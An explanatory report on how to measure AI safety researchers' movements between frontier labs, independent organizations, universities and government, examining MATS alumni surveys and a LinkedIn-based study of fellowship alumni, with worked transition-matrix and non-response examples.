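# Data on career trajectories of AI safety researchers across labs, nonprofits and government

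## How movement between employers is measured

AI safety researchers study how to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because their developers lose control of them. No official register tracks these researchers as they move between AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government bodies. Information about their moves has to be pieced together from surveys of training programmes' alumni, LinkedIn pages, press reports of resignations, staff lists and a few commercial databases. People mostly use these sources to find out which way researchers move on balance, and whether those who join independent organizations stay there. Each question has several numerical answers for the same group of people, depending on what is counted.

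### The sectors

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Safety researchers there work largely on their employer's own models. According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), those at Google DeepMind study what a model's written-out reasoning reveals, build monitors for the AI agents the company runs internally, examine what goes on inside models and assess severe risks.

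An independent safety organization is a nonprofit or small company that works on AI safety and is not part of a frontier lab, university or government. METR, for example, measures what AI agents can do and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded mainly by donations and has not taken funding from AI companies, though it uses their models for free.

At universities, professors often lead AI safety research while also teaching and mentoring graduate students, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Students produce much of the output. The *Progress Report* from CHAI, a safety research centre at Berkeley, lists 32 papers by student researchers in the year to April 2023. Four students finished doctorates that year and moved into three sectors, taking posts at DeepMind, Berkeley AI Research,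 Carnegie Mellon and a new safety research company.

Most technical safety work in government happens in AI institutes, which test or study advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after release, advises policymakers and funds outside research. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

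Everyone else is outside the field, including people who are unemployed or in unrelated jobs. People who do capabilities work, which mainly aims to make AI models more powerful, are also outside it, even if they work in the same building as a lab's safety team.

Fellowships don't fit neatly into any of these categories. A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually paid programme of training and research meant to lead to a job in AI safety or AI policy. The simplest rule is to treat it as a way into the field and count fellows as newcomers when they start their first job. If an analyst instead counts the fellowship as a job at an independent organization, retention there will look very low, because every fellow leaves when the programme ends.

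### From a table of jobs to a matrix

The ideal record is a table with one row per person per job, giving the employer, the role, the start date and the end date. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions two former OpenAI employees whose careers would give these rows:

| Person | Employer | Role | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Governance lead | not given | not given |
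| Jade Leung | UK AI Security Institute | Chief technology officer | not given | current job |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Policy researcher | not given | not given |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project | Founder | not given | not given |

The rows show one move from a frontier lab to government and one to an independent organization. Because the rows have no dates, they don't show what year either move happened or whether there was another job in between.

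*Job-to-Job (J2J) Flows 101* describes the closest thing to a complete record of moves between employers, a database that the U.S. Census Bureau builds from the wage reports employers file for unemployment insurance. The Bureau counts a job whenever a person earns money from an employer in a given quarter. If someone has several jobs at once, the main job is the one that pays most over two consecutive quarters, so a professor with a better-paid part-time post at a frontier lab would count as lab staff. The flow statistics leave out federal employees, independent contractors, workers at some nonprofits and some students who work for universities, which are serious gaps for tracking AI safety researchers. Even where coverage is good, the published figures would not identify safety researchers, because the Bureau breaks them down by industry and by the age and size of the firm.

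From such a table, an analyst can choose two dates, look up each person's sector on both, and count how many people have each pair of sectors. The result is a transition matrix, with a row for each starting sector and a column for each finishing sector. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that counts employment, produces one every month with three states: employed, unemployed and not in the labour force. People on the diagonal were in the same state on both dates. The Bureau separately counts people who enter or leave the surveyed population, for instance by turning 16.

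Comparing a researcher's employer on two dates misses any jobs held in between. If a researcher leaves a university in February for a nonprofit and joins a frontier lab in October, comparing one January with the next shows a single move from university to lab. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* by counting a move whenever two consecutive jobs in someone's profile belong to different parent companies. They date the move by the start of the new job. Their method would find two moves in this example if the data included all three employers. It doesn't count a move from Google to Google DeepMind, because both belong to the same parent company.

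Yearly snapshots can miss whole moves as well as intermediate employers. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) compares professors' affiliations from one year to the next and finds 12,207 moves. It counts a move only when a professor has no employer in common between the two years, and it excludes exits from academia. Excluding exits is reasonable for a study of universities, but in AI safety it would drop every professor who left academia for a frontier lab, one of the moves people most want to know about.

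### Stocks, flows and rates

A stock is the number of people in a sector on a given date. A flow is the number who move during a period. Write N(A→B) for the number of people who are in sector A at the start of a period and in sector B at its end, and S(A) for the stock of A at the start. Then:

- gross flow from A to B = N(A→B)
- net flow from A to B = N(A→B) − N(B→A)
- retention rate of A = N(A→A) ÷ S(A)
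- placement rate = alumni who hold a given kind of job at a stated time after a programme ÷ all alumni of that programme

The number of people in a group at the end of a period (the stock) should equal the number at the start, plus everyone who arrived, minus everyone who left (the flows). This is a useful check on the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing its flows continuously after 1952 because they failed this check, and resumed only once its researchers had worked out how to reconcile them with the stocks. Nobody can run the check on AI safety as a whole because there is no reliable 2026 count of the field.

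### One hundred people over one year

Suppose 100 people work on AI safety on 1 January: 40 in frontier labs, 30 in independent organizations, 20 in universities and 10 in government. All the numbers are invented. A year later the matrix looks like this, with rows for where people started and columns for where they finished.

| | Labs | Independent | Universities | Government | Outside | Total at start |
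|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 34 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 40 |
| Independent | 6 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| Universities | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Government | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Outside (newcomers) | 5 | 12 | 6 | 2 | – | 25 |
| Total at end | 50 | 38 | 19 | 12 | 6 | |

Six people moved from independent organizations to labs and two moved the other way, a net loss of four for the independent organizations. Those organizations still grew from 30 people to 38. They also had a net loss of one person to government and a net gain of two from universities, while twelve newcomers joined them and one person left the field (−4 − 1 + 2 + 12 − 1 = 8). The two headcounts alone don't show the net loss to labs. The independent organizations may also have replaced experienced staff with beginners, which headcounts don't show either.

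The net flow between labs and government is zero because one person moved in each direction. If the concern is officials testing the products of a former or future employer, both moves matter and the zero net flow is not reassuring.

The measured rate of movement also depends on the denominator. The six people who left for labs are 20% of those who started the year in independent organizations, but 12% of those who ended it in labs.

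A report that "most people stay" could be based on retention in an organization, a sector or the field, and these rates can differ widely. Of the 30 people who began in independent organizations, 20 are still in one, so the sector's retention rate is 67%. Retention in the field is 97%, because 29 of the 30 still work on AI safety. If four of the 20 moved from one independent organization to another, only 16 are still with their original employer, and retention by organization is 53%.

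Suppose 20 people finished a fellowship just before the year began, and 16 of them are among the 25 newcomers. The fellowship's placement rate into AI safety work at twelve months is 80%. If nine of those 16 work in independent organizations, the placement rate for that sector is 45% (nine of 20). If the fellowship instead relied on a survey that only 12 alumni answered, 11 of them with safety jobs, it would calculate a rate of 92%. The gap between 80% and 92% is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not.

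### Deciding what counts as safety work

These counts assume that the 100 people have already been identified as safety researchers. If two of the six who moved from independent organizations to labs joined teams that do capabilities work, a strict definition of the field would put them in the "outside" column. The gross flow to labs would drop from six to four and the net flow from four to two, though nobody's job has changed. A table that records only employers also will not show when a researcher leaves the field by transferring from a lab's safety team to its product team.

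Two classifications of the same research papers show how much the definition of safety can matter. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify conference papers by title and abstract, counting as safety only work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. An earlier scheme by Roytburg and Miller was broader and included topics such as robustness, a model's ability to cope with unusual inputs. Of 1,882 papers that the broader scheme classified as safety, Silva's classified 27.3% as safety, 31.0% as reliability research, 32.1% as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. The two schemes agreed on nearly all papers at the main ethics conferences but on only 37.3% at NeurIPS, one of the large machine-learning conferences that publish most of the peer-reviewed technical safety work. People may be easier to classify than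 papers because a career provides more information than an abstract, but if a narrower definition can shrink a count of researchers by a similar amount, that count will not support fine comparisons between sectors.

Team names have become a less reliable way to identify safety researchers inside labs. In 2024, much of Google DeepMind's work on its framework for severe risks took place within the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar report, many teams across Google shared that work, while some of the safety team's researchers worked closely with the teams that build Gemini, the company's main model. Counting only the named safety team will therefore miss people elsewhere who work on the framework, but counting every team that does some safety work will include many people who spend most of their time on something else.

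It also matters whether a study labels the person or each job. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), which uses about 460 million job records from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, treats anyone with an AI keyword in a job title or description as an AI worker. Li and colleagues, using the same company's data, label each job separately and classify a move by the job the person leaves. If that rule were applied to AI safety, a move from a safety job to an advertising firm would count as a safety move, but a move in the other direction would not. The data would then include everyone who left the field and no one who entered it, so the hypothetical nonprofits above would seem to be shrinking.

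### Which source fills which cell

No existing source covers the whole table of jobs, and some cannot be used to measure flows at all. METR's staff page lists 25 people under the title "Technical Staff" without start or end dates, so it shows only who is on staff at one time. Two copies of the page saved a year apart would show who had joined and who had left, but not where they came from or went. A list of departures omits the colleagues who stayed, so it lacks the denominator needed to calculate a retention rate. Analysts also cannot simply combine cells from different sources into one matrix, because the dates and the definitions of safety work rarely match.

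| Kind of source | What it can fill | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship alumni surveys | Where newcomers from one programme work at a stated time; placement rates | Newcomers who took other routes; alumni who do not answer |
| Hand-coded public profiles | Employer, role and dates for a chosen list of people | People without a public profile; changes of work within one employer |
| Commercial workforce databases | Employer, title and dates for very large numbers of people | Whether a job was safety work; people without online profiles |
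| Affiliations on papers | An author's employer in each year with a publication | People who publish nothing; exact dates of moves |
| Lists of departures | Named exits from labs, sometimes with the next employer | People who stayed; people who arrived |
| Staff pages and staff records | The stock of one organization; with dates, its retention rate | Usually the previous and next employers |
| Estimates of the field's size | Row and column totals | Every cell inside the matrix |

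## What the MATS fellowship reports about its alumni

MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. Ryan Kidd, who now co-directs it, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he was one of five participants in its pilot. Fellows spend twelve weeks on a research project, mostly in Berkeley or London, under mentors from frontier labs, independent organizations and government. About three quarters then continue for another six to twelve months, according to MATS (2026).

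MATS alumni are the best-documented newcomers to the field, partly because there are so many of them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 podcast interview with Kidd, calls MATS the largest source of new AI safety researchers in the world, with 446 alumni. The host is a donor and MATS sponsors the show, which is reason to discount the praise, but the headcount matches MATS's own. A more useful source is MATS's 2024 survey of its early alumni. MATS published the answers, along with corrections to its own mistakes.

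### The 2024 survey

The fullest account is the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which utilistrutil (a forum username), Gil and colleagues posted for the programme in September 2024. Earlier that year, MATS had surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received answers from 72 of them, or 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. In April 2024, the AI safety conference TAIS 2024 announced that MATS had supported 213 scholars in five programmes. Subtracting the 63 in the fifth programme leaves 150, close to the total implied by the survey.

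About 35 survey respondents (49%) were working or interning on alignment or control, which means trying to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, or limiting the damage if that fails. Another 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently. These two groups make up the 78% that MATS put at the top of its report. One person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. The remaining 15 or so were doing something else, and presumably include a postdoctoral researcher who worked on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time.

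"Independently" here means without an employer, not at an independent safety organization. A matrix of sectors has no row for these people unless an analyst adds one. Working independently may be a stopgap for some of them. One alumnus had spent years applying for AI safety jobs and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

MATS published no breakdown by employer, so the survey doesn't show how many alumni went to frontier labs and how many to nonprofits. When a reader asked about this, MATS replied that safety staff at the labs had generally ticked the alignment and control box, and that it was tracing each person's employer separately because the survey data were incomplete.

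The 78% also combines answers given at different times after the programme. Members of the pilot answered about two years after taking part, while people from summer 2023 answered within a year, so the figure isn't a placement rate at any fixed time. (MATS did use a fixed window for scholars in its later spring 2024 extension, 61% of whom were working full-time on AI safety within five months.) "Working/interning" is also vague, since an internship may end in a few weeks. One respondent's current work was a project at AI Safety Camp, itself a training programme, so that person had not yet entered the field if a first job marks entry.

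### The alumni who ticked "capabilities"

MATS first reported 7%, or five people, then corrected the figure to 1.4%, or one person in 72. Two of the five belonged to a later cohort that the survey was not meant to cover, and two more had answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. MATS noted that adding the two late replies would give three in 74, or 4.1%, but thought this misleading because several other alumni of the same cohorts had also answered late and would still be missing from the total.

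MATS published how the three eligible people described their jobs, so readers can judge the labels. One worked on the pretraining team at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text, and improving it makes the model more powerful, so this is capabilities work by almost any definition. Another did "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic. The third was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, and the description doesn't make clear why that counts as capabilities work.

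A rule that classifies jobs by their main aim would count the pretraining job as capabilities work and the start-up job as safety work. The classification of the mixed job would depend on how its holder divides the week. One way to handle such cases is to count full-time equivalents, each equal to one person's full working time. If the mixed job splits evenly, the three people amount to 1.5 capabilities workers and 1.5 safety workers. Few people could report their hours that precisely, though, and a simpler fix is to give mixed jobs their own category and publish the total with and without them.

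MATS said that some people on lab safety teams ticked both "alignment/control" and "capabilities", so the percentages count ticks rather than people. Others with similarly mixed jobs may have ticked only "alignment/control". The job descriptions would settle many of these cases, but MATS published them in full only for the people who ticked "capabilities".

### What the missing 85 could change

About 85 alumni did not answer the survey, which could substantially bias the results. Someone who has left AI safety for a trading firm has little reason to fill in a form from an old fellowship, which would make the 78% figure too high. It would be too low if alumni absorbed in new jobs at labs skipped the form. Nobody outside MATS can tell which effect is larger, but counting none or all of the non-respondents as working in AI safety gives lower and upper bounds.

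Of the respondents, 56 worked in the field. If none of the 85 non-respondents did, the true share would be 56 ÷ 157, or 36%. If all 85 did, it would be 141 ÷ 157, or 90%. The table shows some of the cases in between.

| Non-respondents in the field (of 85) | All alumni in the field (of 157) | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 36% |
| 23 (27%) | 79 | 50% |
| 33 (39%, half the respondents' rate) | 89 | 57% |
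| 66 (78%, the same rate as respondents) | 122 | 78% |
| 85 | 141 | 90% |

Most alumni were working in the field if at least 23 of the 85 non-respondents were. That rate is only about a third of the respondents' rate, so it seems a safe assumption for people who had competed for places in an AI safety fellowship. It would be much less safe to assume that the respondents' rate of 78% applies to all alumni. If independent research doesn't count as a job in the field, the lowest and highest possible shares of alumni in the field drop to 22% and 76%.

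For capabilities work, the limits are too wide to be much use. One respondent reported doing it and 85 people are unknown, so the true number could be anything from 1 to 86, or from under 1% to 55%. The top of that range is absurd, but the survey can't rule out a more plausible figure such as 10%.

Looking alumni up would narrow the range faster than sending them reminders. The width of the range is the number of alumni still unaccounted for divided by 157, so each one MATS traces narrows it by about 0.6 percentage points. Tracing 60 of the 85 would narrow it from 54 points to 16.

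Tracing a random sample would take less work. Suppose MATS picked 30 of the 85 at random, traced all 30, and found that 18 were in the field. (The 30 and 18 are invented.) Applying that 60% to all 85 gives 51 people, and the estimate for all alumni becomes (56 + 51) ÷ 157, or 68%, give or take about eight points. This works only if MATS traces everyone in the sample. If it gives up on people without a LinkedIn page, the estimate will have the same kind of bias as the survey, since people who have left the field may be harder to find.

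### The 80% and 10% figures

In its call for applications due in October 2025, MATS stated that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% of alumni from the same period had co-founded start-ups in the area that were still active. MATS has repeated both figures in its recruiting material ever since, with slightly different wording.

MATS no longer always specifies which alumni its figures cover. One version of its summer 2026 announcement, sent to an academic mailing list, included only alumni who had graduated before 2025. Another, posted on a forum, gave the figure as about 80% of alumni working in the field, without that condition. MATS probably shortened the sentence without recalculating the figure, but the shorter wording covers many more people. In the summer 2025 cohort, 75 of 98 fellows were continuing into the extension. If they count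 as alumni who work on AI safety, the programme is partly counting its own fellows as successes. The figure is best read as applying only to alumni who graduated before 2025.

MATS doesn't say how many people graduated before 2025, but figures in the October call imply at least 250. The 80% included more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and elsewhere. These employers include frontier labs, a government institute, a think tank and independent organizations, but MATS gives only one total for all of them. A breakdown of that total would be the most interesting figure for anyone studying movement between sectors.

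The definition is just as unclear. "AI safety/security" is wider than the 2024 category "alignment/control", because security includes protecting AI systems from theft and attack. In its announcements, MATS doesn't specify whether the 80% includes doctoral students, independent researchers without an employer, or people on another fellowship. It also doesn't give a response rate or the date it checked what people were doing.

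The newer 80% figure doesn't clearly confirm the earlier 78%. For 80% of the original 157 alumni to be in the field, about 70 of the 85 non-respondents (82%) would have to be in it, a higher rate than among respondents. This could happen if some alumni found jobs after 2024. The newer figure also covers later cohorts and uses a wider definition. If MATS traced nearly everyone through public profiles, as it said in 2024 it was doing, the 80% is much better evidence than the survey. If the 80% comes from another voluntary survey, it has the same limits as the 78%.

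The founders' figure has changed meaning too. In October 2025 it covered co-founders of active start-ups. By January 2026 MATS was counting co-founders of "organizations or research teams", more than 30 of them in all, and the share was still around 10%. The January wording would include a research team started inside an existing employer, but the October wording would not. MATS's 2023 list of new teams and organizations started by alumni, for example, included one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an existing nonprofit. Founders also shouldn't be added to the 80%, because someone who runs an AI safety start-up presumably works on AI safety.

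MATS seems dissatisfied with its records. Its *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advert from September, describes the programme's understanding of its impact as more qualitative than it should be. The person hired will decide what to collect about fellows' careers, clean the data that MATS gathers automatically, arrange for informed evaluators to check random samples, and combine the historical records. Until that work is done, the 80% figure is plausible, but it comes from an organization that has an obvious interest in a high number as well as good access to its alumni.

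### Eight to one

Someone from MATS gave a less flattering number in 2026, writing that its "longitudinal" career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. The сomment appeared under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), which argues that programmes like MATS do a great deal of good. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, which funds much of MATS's work. One reader had worried that such programmes also feed people into capabilities work, and another had answered with the percentages from the 2024 survey before MATS's figure was posted.

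Kidd probably wrote the comment, since it refers to "our alumni" and updates an estimate from *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023). The comment dates from around March 2026, when people were discussing the essay.

In the 2024 survey, 35 people had jobs or internships in alignment and control and one worked on capabilities. With independent researchers included, the ratio was 56 to 1. The new ratio of 8 to 1 implies far more capabilities work. If 80% of alumni work in safety and both figures describe the same people, then 10% work on capabilities and 10% do something else. In a group of at least 250, that means at least 25 people working on capabilities.

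Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the two counts. If 16 of the original 157 alumni (about 10%) had been doing capabilities work in 2024, a random sample of 72 alumni would include at most one of those 16 less than 0.1% of the time.

Non-response could account for all of it, since people who had moved to capabilities teams may have been reluctant to tell a safety fellowship. If 15 of the 16 were among the 85 who did not respond, they would make up 18% of the non-respondents, which is plausible.

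Classification could also account for it, even if only a few people were classified differently. Of the 35 respondents who said they worked on alignment or control, if an outside coder moved three to capabilities because of the teams they were on, the ratio would fall from 35:1 to 32:4, or 8:1.

The alumni themselves may also have changed in the two years between the counts. Later cohorts joined, and some people who began in safety may have transferred to other teams. The word "longitudinal" suggests that MATS follows people over time, so the ratio might include every job each person has held. Someone who changed jobs twice would then be counted three times.

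The 8 to 1 ratio is probably the better guide of the two to alumni who have jobs now. It seems to rest on continuing records, and MATS has no motive to exaggerate how many of its alumni build more powerful AI. But the comment gives no counts, dates or coding rules, so it can't be used as evidence that alumni have moved towards capabilities work since 2024. MATS may have got better at counting the alumni who do that work. It would have to apply the same coding rule to the same people at both dates to find out.

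People also disagree about how much the capabilities hires matter. In 2023 MATS estimated that one more safety researcher was worth five to ten more capabilities researchers, partly because most capabilities researchers worked on things of little consequence, such as image generation. The 2026 comment put the break-even point closer to one to 100. By either estimate, a ratio of 8 to 1 looks excellent, but both estimates are guesses and depend on a job's label reflecting its effect. Another commenter under Bergal's essay preferred to ask whether a programme sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI. Someone with that view could also object to a safety job at a frontier lab, and would want to see alumni sorted by employer before being reassured by the ratio.

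### What would have happened without MATS

Alumni give MATS a lot of credit. In the 2024 survey, 63% said they had met a research collaborator through it. Among those who had got past the first round of a job application, only 8% thought MATS had not helped. Most respondents (68%) had published alignment research during or since the programme, and MATS reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. It is unclear how many of them answered only "possibly". The effect on speed is easier to judge, and 10% thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, while 14% thought it had done so by one to six months.

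Founders tend to make the strongest claims for MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, told Bergal that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without it. But a founder of Timaeus, another research organization, thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, more than a year later. A few alumni thought the programme had drawbacks for them. One thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in a machine-learning job, and another came away feeling out of place in the field and less interested in it.

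Alumni don't know what they would have done without MATS, and the way it chooses fellows makes that hard to guess. MATS wrote in 2023 that its mentors generally pick people with strong technical skills who are already involved in AI. Kidd told Haimes that references from leading researchers help alumni succeed, but also that alumni were "overdetermined to be great researchers". If so, many would have done well without MATS.

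MATS has made a similar argument in its own defence. In 2023, critics accused training programmes of drawing people into AI who would otherwise have stayed out and who might end up advancing capabilities. MATS answered that its typical scholar was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that most would have gone into AI regardless. It added that it advertised mainly within the AI safety community and selected people motivated by the risks. That defence is fair, but it weakens the programme's claim to credit, because people already heading into AI and worried about its dangers might have found safety jobs by another route.

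Several programmes can also claim credit for the same career. Hobbhahn named MATS, but he also named the grants that let him start safety research, the people who urged him to found Apollo and the donors who paid for its launch. If every programme on such a list claims the whole career, that career will be counted more than once. In its 2023 survey, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Six named MATS, 82 named a university group and 66 named 80,000 Hours. The low count shouldn't be held against MATS, which was still small in the years the survey mostly covers. Bergal also warns that the funder found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that run such programmes.

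Kidd thinks that without MATS, junior researchers would realistically have to apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails, while organizations would struggle to grow even with extra money. Some of these researchers would still get into the field. The best available test of MATS's effect would be to follow the applicants who only just missed a place. If, to use invented numbers, 80% of fellows and 60% of near misses were working in AI safety two years later, MATS would have made a difference of about 20 percentage points for people near the cut-off. The difference might be larger for weaker candidates and smaller for the strongest, who have other options.

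Even that comparison could overstate the effect on the field. A fellow who gets a job at METR may have taken it from a near miss who would have done it almost as well, in which case the field is no larger. Kidd's remark that organizations struggle to grow suggests that good candidates are scarce and that this doesn't happen often. If jobs are scarce instead, it happens often, and training more people mostly changes who gets hired. The 2024 survey can't show whether candidates or jobs are scarcer, though 39% of respondents said they would benefit from job recommendations.

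MATS advertised for an impact analyst to measure counterfactual and marginal impact instead of counting outcomes, which is the right standard for this work. It planned for the analyst to start by December 2026.

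## Alumni of other fellowships, traced through public profiles

Surveys cover only the alumni who respond, but many people list their jobs on LinkedIn anyway. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes. The nine include MATS, so his results give some idea of whether MATS alumni are unusual.

### How Clay built the dataset

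Clay chose nine fellowships he called "late-stage", meaning he thought they could lead straight to a job. Six mainly do research: MATS, ERA, Pivotal, GovAI, IAPS and PIBBSS. GovAI and IAPS concentrate on policy, and PIBBSS looks for people with research experience, such as doctoral students. Talos Network, which works on European AI policy, and Tarbell, which trains journalists, put more effort into placing fellows with employers. The ninth is Apart Labs. Clay admits the selection was somewhat arbitrary.

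The work seems to date from summer 2025, when Clay was apparently taking part in Impact Research Groups, a student programme in London. Joe Hardie, co-director of the organization that runs it, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that students typically spend a few hours a week on their projects. A set of 647 profiles is large for a project of that scale.

Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he guesses that they make up between a third and a half of all alumni. The programmes' own headcounts fit that guess. He found 218 people from MATS, which had 446 alumni by January 2026 (49%), and 67 from Pivotal, which had 129 by spring 2026 (52%). He also found 84 from ERA, at most 42% of the more than 200 people it has supported. The headcounts include some alumni who took part after Clay collected his data, so his coverage at the time was probably a little better.

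| Programme | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Before this one | After this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 21.2% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 25.8% | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
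| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The rows add up to 665, not 647, probably because some people attended two of the nine programmes and are counted in both rows. The percentages for Tarbell and IAPS mean very little, since a single IAPS fellow accounts for eight percentage points.

### People who do several fellowships

About one fellow in five (139 people) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 did one afterwards, so 13 did both. Clay was surprised that so few had done one before, and inferred that these programmes mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence of fellowships. He thinks people tend to leave less competitive programmes off their profiles, so the true share is probably higher.

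ERA tends to come earlier in that sequence than MATS. Of the 84 ERA fellows, 17 (20.2%) went on to another fellowship and eight had done one before. Of the 218 MATS fellows, 15 (6.9%) went on to another and 33 had done one before. The difference in the share who went on to another fellowship is too large to put down to chance, but timing may explain part of it. Clay included current participants, who have not had a chance to do a later fellowship, and MATS has grown quickly, so a large share of its fellows are recent.

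Clay also counted how many people had moved directly from one programme to another, in either direction. On the technical side, the most common moves were between MATS and SPAR (13 people), MATS and AI Safety Camp (nine), and MATS and ARENA (seven). Just as many people had moved between GovAI and ERA (13), GovAI and IAPS (nine), and GovAI and Talos (seven), though GovAI has about half as many profiles as MATS. Six people had moved between MATS and ERA, and four between MATS and Talos.

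These link counts don't match the table. They show nine people moving between IAPS and GovAI, but only four of the 12 people in the IAPS row did any other fellowship. Clay may have identified some IAPS fellows from their GovAI entries without adding them to the IAPS row. The links are reliable enough to show that the technical and policy programmes form two loose groups, but not to calculate how many of one programme's alumni went to another.

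If Clay counted only moves between different programmes, his figures also leave out people who repeated the same one. A commenter on his post had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort, on average, had done MATS before.

Clay thought it inefficient for more than 10% of fellows to do another fellowship afterwards. The commenter who gave the MATS figure compared repeat fellowships to students doing several internships before they graduate, and another suggested that some people need six months of funding and mentorship to change careers while others need three. Someone else wondered how many return mainly for the money, in which case a grant might suit them better. The dataset can't show who is right, because a profile doesn't record whether a person turned down a job to do another fellowship or couldn't get a job.

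Pivotal has listed places at MATS, IAPS and GovAI among its fellows' outcomes, although a second fellowship is not yet a job in the field.

### Where the fellows worked

Clay roughly estimated that 80% of alumni worked in AI safety, most of them in the nonprofit sector. Applied to all 647 people, that would be about 518. When a reader asked about frontier labs, Clay replied that around 30 fellows (4.5%) worked at one, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. He gave no number for the safety teams, so the total at frontier labs is unknown.

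He said he had produced these figures very quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own subjective judgement to decide who worked in AI safety. When a reader asked for his definition, he replied that he had no formal one and had been "eyeballing it a bit". A second coder might reach quite a different percentage, since two schemes for classifying conference papers gave very different results.

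Clay found it encouraging that the average across fellowships matched the 80% that MATS reports for its own alumni. But a third of his profiles came from MATS, so the two figures partly cover the same people. If the MATS alumni in his data averaged 80%, those from the other eight programmes must have averaged about the same. Clay agreed with the reader that this would be surprising.

Including current participants probably didn't distort the result much. If a hypothetical 100 of the 647 were still on their fellowships and Clay counted all of them as working in AI safety, the share without them would be 418 out of 547, or 76%.

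The missing profiles are a bigger worry. One commenter noticed the gap between Clay's 218 MATS fellows and the programme's 446, and suggested that people who have left the field may see no point in listing a fellowship their new employers won't recognize, while senior people who stayed may have removed it to avoid unsolicited messages. The commenter thought the first explanation more likely, which would make the 80% too high. If the alumni Clay couldn't find were only half as likely to work in AI safety as those he found, the overall share would be 60% if he had found half of all alumni, and 53% if he had found a third.

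The number of alumni in capabilities work could be higher or lower than the 30 at frontier labs. Some of the 30 may work on policy or security, or do safety research on a team without "safety" in its name, as happens at Google DeepMind. Other alumni, not included in the 30, may build more powerful models at companies that aren't frontier labs. Clay could also have counted some of the 30 among the 80%. The ratio of 518 to 30, about 17 to one, therefore measures something different from the eight to one that MATS has reported for its alumni in safety and capabilities.

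The finding about nonprofits is more directly relevant to which way people move. If it is right, most fellows who stay in AI safety have not gone to frontier labs. But Clay didn't separate independent safety organizations from the many universities and think tanks that are also nonprofits. The finding also describes people at one moment, some only months out of a fellowship, and they may well have moved since.

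### What a recoded dataset could answer

Clay suggests that others use the data to work out how many alumni are still in AI safety one, two and three years after their fellowship. An analyst would need each fellowship's end date and the dates of every later job. For the one-year rate, they would take everyone who finished at least a year before the profiles were collected and check what each was doing one year after finishing.

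In an invented example, 500 people finished a fellowship at least one year ago, 350 of them at least two years ago and 200 at least three. If 400 of the 500 were in AI safety one year after finishing, 270 of the 350 after two years and 150 of the 200 after three, the retention rates would be 80%, 77% and 75%. The decline might only mean that the earliest cohorts were less committed from the start. An analyst could rule that out by following the same 200 people through all three anniversaries.

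Small programmes are hard to compare by how many of their fellows join a particular lab, because one person can noticeably change the percentage. If ten MATS fellows and one IAPS fellow had joined Anthropic, that would be 5% of MATS fellows and 8% of IAPS fellows, making IAPS look like the better route. Combining the policy programmes would give more stable percentages. The analyst would also have to separate fellows who went straight to a lab from those who spent two years at a nonprofit first, because the second group left independent organizations to join the lab.

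Tracing fellows through their profiles is worth doing only with a written definition of safety work. Two people should apply the definition separately to the same sample of profiles and report how often they agree. Clay also hopes to compare fellows' academic backgrounds and what each programme looks for in applicants. He doesn't yet have a method for estimating how many fellows would have entered the field without a fellowship, and has asked for help.

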